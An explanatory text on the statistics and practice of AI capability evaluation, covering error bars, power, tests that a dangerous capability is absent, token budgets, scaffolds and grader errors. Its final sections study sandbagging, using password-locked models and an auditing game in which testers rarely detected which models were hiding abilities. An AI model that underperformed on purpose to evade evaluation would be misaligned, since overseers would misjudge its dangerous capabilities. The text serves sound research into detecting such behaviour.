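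The correction can be large on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a model's score on DROP. The standard error is 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 points if they are grouped by passage. Paraphrases of the same question are dependent in the same way, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups them when estimating error. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

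A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and averaging several runs removes some of that noise, but not the luck in which questions are on the test. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and even unlimited repetition cuts it by only two thirds.

In Kaur's view, a red-teaming expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the clean record look about a hundred times longer than it is.

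### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Evaluators often test for a difference, such as whether a new model solves more problems than an old one. Finding no difference is a kind of failed test, and its weight as evidence depends on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real difference the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

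For two models answering the same n questions, Miller gives this formula:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Here δ is the minimum detectable effect. The accepted error rates determine z₁ and z₂, which add up to 2.8 for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers vary between runs, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs.

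Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms equal to 1/6. With one run per question, the test can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 percentage points. Ten runs per question lower this to about 7.5 points. No number of runs would lower it below 6.6 points, because extra runs do not reduce ω²/n. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions, even with no run-to-run noise.

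Held and colleagues propose using power in place of sensitivity, which gives a finding of no difference a likelihood ratio too. At 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21, so a 50% chance that there is a difference of the specified size falls to 17%. At 30% power, the ratio is 0.74 and the chance falls only to 42%.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a null result can rule out. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends setting it before the test to the smallest difference that would change a decision. Jarmak also reports that single-run scores on a well-known programming benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 recorded attempts. Many published improvements are smaller than this variation.

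### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

A company or regulator may need to decide whether a model's success rate at a dangerous task is below a set limit. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent. The evaluator first chooses the limit, p₀, and assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀. The evaluator may reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely in testing that the result would be improbable at a rate of p₀ or higher.

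To show at the 5% level that a model's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Allowing one success raises the number to 473. The test that allows no successes often fails to clear models whose rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. The usual method is the sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets out step by step. The evaluator picks two rates to tell apart, say 1% and 0.1%, and keeps a running total:

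- Each failure adds ln(0.999 / 0.99), or 0.009, in favour of the lower rate.
- Each success subtracts ln(0.01 / 0.001), or 2.3.
- The test stops in favour of the lower rate at 2.89 and in favour of the higher rate at −2.25.

These stopping points allow a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose rate is 1% and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to clear one whose rate is 0.1%. If every trial fails, the test stops after 320 trials, according to the formula in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). The shortest fixed-length test with the same error limits takes 473, so stopping early saves about a third of the trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The simple rule of clearing a model after 299 failed trials in a row is shorter still, but only because it allows more wrong refusals. It would clear a model with a rate of 0.1%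 only 74% of the time.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, points out that the sequential test's exact error guarantees hold only at the two rates chosen in advance. The evaluator should therefore choose those rates cautiously.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% limit, each capability would need 528 clean trials instead of 299.

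A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power to support the limits implied by their policy claims. For example, if a safety claim implies that a model succeeds in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts, a hundred trials cannot support it, even if the model fails all of them. The calculations assume that trials are independent, and they bound the model's success rate only under the prompts and tools used. Better elicitation could reveal a higher rate.

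### A clean record against one observed harm

Kaur asks how a clean record compares with a single harmful output as evidence about a model. Both results have to bear on the same question, so Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with a certain rate of harm and one with half that rate. For n prompts without any harm, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is:

((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

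If one of the n prompts produces a harmful output, the ratio roughly doubles, because such an output is twice as probable at the higher rate. The table gives both ratios for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Values below 1 favour the safer hypothesis.

| Rates compared | No harm in 520 | One harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
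| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When harm is rare, a clean record is almost no evidence either way, since both hypotheses predict it. A single harm is then stronger evidence, though never more than a factor of two. The two results carry equal weight when the higher of the two hypothesized rates is about 0.13%. Above that, according to Kaur, the clean record is stronger evidence, and at 1% it has 1.4 times the weight of a single harm.

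That comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because at 1% the higher hypothesis predicts about five harms in 520 prompts. Seeing just one is therefore evidence for the safer hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges. A single harm points towards danger and is still outweighed by a clean record only when the higher hypothesis puts the rate between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

Whether a model can produce a harmful output *at all* is a different question, and often the one people mean when they ask about a capability. One success that others can reproduce is nearly enough to show that it can. If successes are rare, finding none in testing is very weak evidence that it can't.

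Kaur also applies the formula to skilled attackers, replacing the two rates of harm with the probabilities that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, making it as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires the attack's success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models, and evaluators rarely report even the first.

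Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a 1% rate. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed to exclude a 0.1% rate. Both minimums assume that the prompts are independent and that the scoring stays fixed. The results apply to real use only if the prompts resemble what users and attackers send.

### Sensitivity that changes with the level of danger

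A single sensitivity figure can hide the fact that evaluators test some levels of ability much more thoroughly than others. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing all dangers on one scale, here from 0 to 10. At each level the tests have a detection rate, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test. The probability that the tests miss a model's crossing of a danger threshold is:

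P(miss) = exp(−total detection rate between the threshold and the model's true level)

Suppose the threshold is 5, the model's true level is 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 per unit. The total detection rate between 5 and 10 is then 2.5, and the tests miss the crossing with probability e^(−2.5), or 8%. If testing is sparse above level 6, with a detection rate of 0.1 per unit, the total falls to 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. These rates reproduce the figures of just under 0.1 and 0.4 that Bova and colleagues report. If the threshold lies well inside the sparsely tested region, the chance of a miss rises above 80%.

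So an AI system can fail every test above a threshold it has crossed because there are few good tests there. Doubling the number of easy tests would not help, since the formula uses only the chance of detection above the threshold. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real set of tests, and the formula assumes that dangers fit on one scale and that no test gives a false pass. It also multiplies the chances of a miss at different levels as if they were independent. If all the harder tests share a blind spot, the true chance of missing the crossing is higher than the formula gives.

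## Giving the model a fair chance to succeed

An evaluator can raise a test's sensitivity by removing obstacles that would make even a capable model fail. In many current tests the model works as an agent. A program called a scaffold lets it act step by step, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results. The transcript records every step, so it often shows which obstacle the model hit.

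| Obstacle | Sign in the transcript | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | The run stops in the middle of useful work | Raise the limit on tokens, steps or time |
| Only one attempt | Identical runs sometimes succeed and sometimes fail | Allow more runs, or more answers per run |
| Poor tools or scaffold | Tool errors repeat, or the model forgets what it found earlier | Repair the tools and try a second scaffold |
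| Confusing format | The right answer appears in the wrong place or form | Rewrite the instructions and add an example |
| Refusal | The model declines, or a content filter cuts it off | Count refusals separately and test a version without the filter |
| Faulty grader | A right answer gets no credit, or no grade at all | Check grades by hand, then regrade |

A pass/fail score hides most of these signs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model scores zero if it carries out 90% of a procedure correctly but gets the last step wrong, and recommends adding checkpoints. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* advises evaluators to measure a baseline, run a pilot to catch obvious failures, and record the changes that did not help as well as those that did.

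### Failures that belong to the test

Grading errors are the easiest to fix, because the evaluator can regrade old transcripts without running the model again. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded transcripts from a test in which agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower across nine models than one written for this test. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. The grader had scored only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% of the other's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

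Regrading raised the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged, so that part is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed conversations. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write training data, excludes runs that yield no evidence from the average and counts them separately.

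Sometimes the grader checks for something the instructions don't mention. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and found defects in 28 of them. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions didn't match the checking program. One program, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions didn't say so. Other tasks had broken when outside software changed, or allowed too little memory or disk space. Repairing the tasks changed some scores by more than 10 points. Nineteen of the 28 were hard tasks, so the defects mostly held back the stronger agents.

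A sample of human grades shows how often an automatic grader is wrong. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compares strict and lenient graders with human labels on precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, so low recall makes capable models look incapable.

Tool failures are easier to spot. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to rate tool failures in each transcript from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a required tool was often unavailable and the agent failed as a result. Transcripts can also expose false passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major scaffold bug this way, but only after finishing its evaluations. Liu reports that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

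Refusals can occur on harmless tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a content filter stopped 28 runs, all on two questions from a test of general assistance. Where refusals are common, evaluators should report the success rate on attempted tasks alongside the raw score. It is harder to detect when a model holds back without openly refusing, and evaluators may have to train the model further to find out what it can do.

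### What a larger budget buys

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's score depends on its token budget, which covers all the tokens it reads and writes in a run, including its reasoning. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They also included earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and one with five.

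| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 86 | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
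| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag | Hacking puzzles | 71 | – | 50M | – |
| The Last Ones | 32-step network attack | 1 | – | 100M | – |

The researchers gave every model the same simple help. When a run grew long, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The run stopped if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

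On the five main benchmarks, each model did five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the cybersecurity tests, models were also told when they had succeeded.

The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

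The small Terminal-Bench gain is also easy to misread. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports much larger gains from a starting point of 1 million tokens, about 25% on the two software benchmarks. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one scaffold than with another, and a longer time limit closed the gap.

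Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. In software engineering and cybersecurity, agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

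Large token budgets need not make each run very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security firm Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The two organisations suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This typically falls as the budget grows and then rises again. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants cheap successes, but an evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent should go higher, because some tasks are solved only at budgets where the cost per success is no longer at its lowest.

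### When the score stops rising

If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model could do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the climb over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

To get the slope in points per tenfold increase in token budget, divide the rise in score over the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.30. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, the slope is 1.5 / 0.30, or about 5 points. The researchers count a slope below 1 point as a plateau, which corresponds to a rise of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

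By this measure, all ten models were still improving at the cap on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were all six on Terminal-Bench and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam gave mixed results.

The measure's strictness depends on the number of runs. On capture-the-flag, each model made 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks), and two late successes are enough to count as "still improving". On FrontierMath, each model made 120 runs across both conditions, and a single late success gives a slope of 2.8, so a plateau means the model solved nothing in the second half of the budget.

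A plateau also does not show that the model has reached its limit, because the runs may have stopped for another reason. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A higher token cap could not have helped those runs, since they had stopped using tokens. On Terminal-Bench, some of the remaining failures may come from defects in the benchmark that Buchanan and colleagues later found, since McFadyen and colleagues used the unrepaired version.

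Spending the same tokens differently can raise a score that has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
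| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

HealthBench, the benchmark with the clearest plateau, gained the most from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents on four other benchmarks kept improving as the budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that at the largest budgets, extra tokens in one run helped less than fresh attempts would have.

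AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. That could show that the model had enough tokens in a test, but not that it had the right tools.

### One model, three scaffolds

Starace measured how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question under each of three scaffolds:

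- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** the model takes three roles in turn, planning the next steps, carrying them out and judging the answer.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a complete plan, then follows it in a fresh conversation.

Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The scaffold changes at least one model's Level 1 accuracy by 10 points or more | Confirmed: Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 23% to 46% |
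| Stronger models depend less on the scaffold | Failed overall: Claude Opus 4.7 varied most at Level 2 |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Mostly held for the Claude models; no clear Level 2 advantage for the other two |
| Planner-then-executor does better on questions with files | Failed: 1 of 10 comparisons supported it, and that one did not survive a check |

The accuracies at Level 2 show how far a comparison between models can depend on the scaffold:

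| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

With ReAct, Opus scored well below Gemini and GPT-5.5. With planner-actor-rater, it scored above both.

The 28-point gap for Opus is probably an upper estimate. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a bug in the provider's software, which affected only the Claude models. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The bug occurred after the scaffold had trimmed earlier steps from a long run, so the excluded runs may have been on harder questions, and leaving them out may inflate the scores of the two scaffolds that lost the most runs.

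The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so its scores reflect the tools as well as the scaffold. The other two scaffolds had the same tools, but their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku and by 11 points in the opposite direction for Gemini. No scaffold was best for every model, so an evaluator should try at least two before concluding that a model can't do something. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so even the best scores may understate what these models can do.

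The information an evaluator gives an agent can matter even more than the agent's budget. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and specialist models to use. The researchers varied the information, the time limit, the size of the main model, its reasoning and the instructions to check its work. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed its checking, but giving it a dedicated verification tool did. About 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same set-up, so a difference between two single runs is weak evidence about either scaffold.

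### What generous rules cost

More attempts and feedback raise a test's sensitivity, but they also give a model without the capability more chances to pass. Suppose that on a question with four options, a capable model picks the right one 60% of the time and a guesser 25% of the time, and that each attempt is independent unless there is feedback.

| Rule | Capable model passes | Guesser passes | LR+ | LR− |
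|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Three attempts, any correct answer counts | 94% | 58% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Three attempts, at least two must be correct | 65% | 16% | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| Four attempts with feedback, any correct answer counts | 100% | 100% | 1 | – |

Starting from even odds, a failure on one attempt lowers the probability that the model has the capability to 35%, and a failure on all three attempts lowers it to 13%. But allowing three attempts also makes a pass weaker evidence, raising the probability to only 62%, compared with 71% when one attempt is allowed. With four attempts and feedback, a model that is guessing can try every option. Every model then passes, so the test can't show which ones have the capability.

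The lenient rule therefore suits an evaluator who wants a failure to be good evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the two-out-of-three rule suits one who wants a pass to be good evidence that the model has it. However, a model is much less likely to pass a hard task if it must succeed twice. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 26% chance of at least two.

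The better solution is a task whose answer is hard to guess. If a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, a guesser given ten attempts passes only about 1% of the time, while a model that is right 60% of the time on each attempt almost always passes. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Some guessing may remain, because a short exact answer can have few plausible values. Resubmitting answers raised scores on this benchmark by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without, but the results do not show how much of the difference came from eliminating wrong guesses.

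Feedback is realistic when the user would have it too. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and a programmer can run the code, but a patient with a medical question usually can't check the answer. Counting a task as solved if any submission is correct has the same problem, since a user has to know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

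Many attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts an answer with probability p, the chance of at least one false pass in N independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader was more likely to reject a right answer (12%) than to accept a wrong one (about 0.05%). If every attempt at a question is wrong and grading errors are independent, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is about 0.5% for ten attempts and 4.9% for a hundred.

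HealthBench grades were much noisier. For 17% of the answers checked, the grader's score was more than 0.2 too high. A score of 0.38 counted as a pass in the ten-run comparison. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, because about as many scores were too low. That is true of an average, but a task counted as solved if any run passed, so scores that were too high affected the result more than scores that were too low. If ten answers each deserved 0.2 and independently had a 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 84% of the time. The errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the rise from 50% to 78% could still be grading noise.

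### What a reader needs in order to interpret a failure

An evaluator who reports that a model failed should also report:

- the exact model, prompts, tools and scaffold, and whether reasoning was on
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and cost, and the share of failed runs that hit each limit
- the score at several budgets, with the slope over the last doubling
- the number of runs per task and of submissions per run, and the feedback after each submission
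- whether the first, the last or any correct submission counts, and how often a guesser would pass
- the share of runs that ended in a refusal, a tool error or no grade, and how the score treats them
- the version of the grader and its error rates against human grades

Few published evaluations fully report the limits on the model's attempts. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards that gave results on their seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% stated no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no limit on steps. Nearly half did not say how many answers the model could submit.

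## Checking the test on models known to have the capability

A larger budget or a better scaffold should raise a test's sensitivity, but the evaluator still needs to measure that sensitivity by running the test on models known to have the capability and counting how many pass. Biologists check their assays in the same way. A laboratory measuring an enzyme in unknown samples also runs a positive control, which is a sample to which it has added the pure enzyme. If the assay doesn't detect the enzyme there, the assay is faulty, and its negative results on the other samples are very weak evidence that they lack the enzyme.

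A handful of controls can't establish a high sensitivity. If n capable models all pass, the formula for a clean record of failures works in reverse and gives the lowest sensitivity that the result leaves open at the 95% standard:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If two out of two controls pass, the test's sensitivity could still be as low as 22%, and if eleven out of eleven pass, it could be as low as 76%. Showing that the sensitivity is at least 95% takes 59 passes in a row. The controls also have to be independent, as the failures did.

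### Ordinary controls

The simplest positive control is a stronger model. If it passes, the task is solvable, the tools work and the grader accepts a right answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) kept only the 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 had solved, so each problem had at least one answer that counted as correct. But the control has to be good at the specific task, and a larger model isn't always better at it. In a tic-tac-toe test from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B won or drew 97% of its games against a perfect opponent, and some much larger models did worse.

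The evaluator can also give the tested model a task it can certainly do, in the same set-up. If a model fails a hacking test and also can't open an unprotected file, its tools are probably broken. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, chose hard-to-spot security flaws that their model had found in at least four of six attempts. The model found 71% of the flaws set aside for testing. Models tend to do a little worse on items chosen because they succeeded on them before, so the baseline for a later test was 71%, not 100%.

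Neither control covers a model that has the ability but doesn't show it, either because nobody has found the right prompt or because the model is sandbagging (performing below its real ability on an evaluation). To check whether a test would detect a hidden ability, the evaluator needs a model that has one and separate proof that it does.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Someone with the password can measure what the model can really do, and someone without it sees only the bad answers. The researchers can then try to bring out the ability without the password and calculate how much of the gap they recover:

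share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

The main method was fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here on examples of correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed far below their true level, however many examples they got.

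For cases where people can recognise a right answer but can't write good examples, Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded the locked models for right answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues used password-locked models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed and three that were honest. The other team had to work out which were which.

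The organisers needed proof that the two models really were underperforming. On at least one task, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, and the password could not contain any help with the task. The difference also had to be repeatable and statistically significant (p < 0.05) on 100 questions by McNemar's test. This test ignores the questions on which the password made no difference. If b is the number that the model got right only with the password, and c the number it got right only without it, then:

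χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose b is 15 and c is 5. The gap is 10 points and χ² is 5, so the model qualifies. If b is 30 and c is 20, the gap is still 10 points, but χ² is 2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The organisers could use a password to prove that a model had an ability, but they had no way to prove that a model lacked one. An "honest" model that had got worse during preparation might also have been hiding an ability, so they required honest models to score no more than five points below the models they came from.

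In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared one of the two that were underperforming. In the second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average, so detection was unreliable in both phases.

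Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were underperforming. The testers trained one underperforming model, Cedar, repeatedly on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written to a question from the evaluation. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. The testers ran out of time to try this with the other underperforming model, Oak, on the hacking puzzles where it was underperforming. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak gained about 35 points.

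But some honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the testers knew to be honest, gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Part of these gains may be due to luck, because the testers trained for many rounds and kept the version with the biggest improvement.

Suppose that training always produces a clear gain in an underperforming model and does so in 30% of honest ones. Starting from even odds, a gain raises the probability that the model was underperforming to 1 / 1.3, or 77%, and the lack of a gain lowers it to zero. The drop to zero depends on the assumption that training always produces a gain in underperforming models, which here rests on two models. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first checking whether it is present.

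### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, so training added about 22 points that the password did not account for. The password may have unlocked only part of what Oak could do, or the training may have taught it something.

The same doubt applies to any gain after fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish prompts that reveal knowledge from prompts that supply it, using the example of translating French words. Telling a model to act as a professional translator may reveal that it knows French, but putting a French dictionary in the prompt supplies the knowledge. Fine-tuning can also either reveal knowledge or supply it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

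A hidden ability and a missing one can both score zero before training, so the starting score doesn't distinguish them. The number of training examples needed is more useful. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one example may be enough to bring out a hidden ability. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already add, one example shows it which kind of answer to give, whereas a model that can't add still has to learn addition.

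They measure the difference in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/4, that answer costs 2 bits, and a less expected answer costs more. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the costs of the training answers, each measured before the model trains on it, and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

EDL = total cost of n training answers − n × average cost of a new answer after training

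Suppose a model's first answer takes 5 bits to encode and each of the next nine takes 1 bit. After training, new answers also take 1 bit each, so the EDL is 14 − 10 = 4 bits. Another model needs 1,000 examples, at an average of 3 bits each, to reach the same level, so its EDL is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 bits. The small EDL suggests that training revealed an ability the model already had, while the large one suggests that training taught a new ability. *Bits That Count*, published in 2026, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and confirms with controlled experiments that the difference depends on what the model already knew.

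Training a model on random labels is a way to check the measure. The model can memorise the labels, but that doesn't help it predict new ones, so the EDL should average about zero. Donoway and colleagues also recommend scoring only the answer. Otherwise a model that learns to write "The answer is 57" instead of "57" will seem to have gained an ability.

If training only a few weights brings out a capability, that can also suggest the model already had it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But there may be no sharp line between revealing a capability and teaching it, because training can strengthen a faint association the model already had. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned medical codes more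 accurately when it already had some hidden knowledge of them.

The number of examples a model needs can also be a misleading sign of whether it already had the capability. The password-locked models needed hundreds of examples to unlock their multiple-choice ability, although they already had it. On tic-tac-toe, most models, including honest ones, reached nearly 100% after a single example. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

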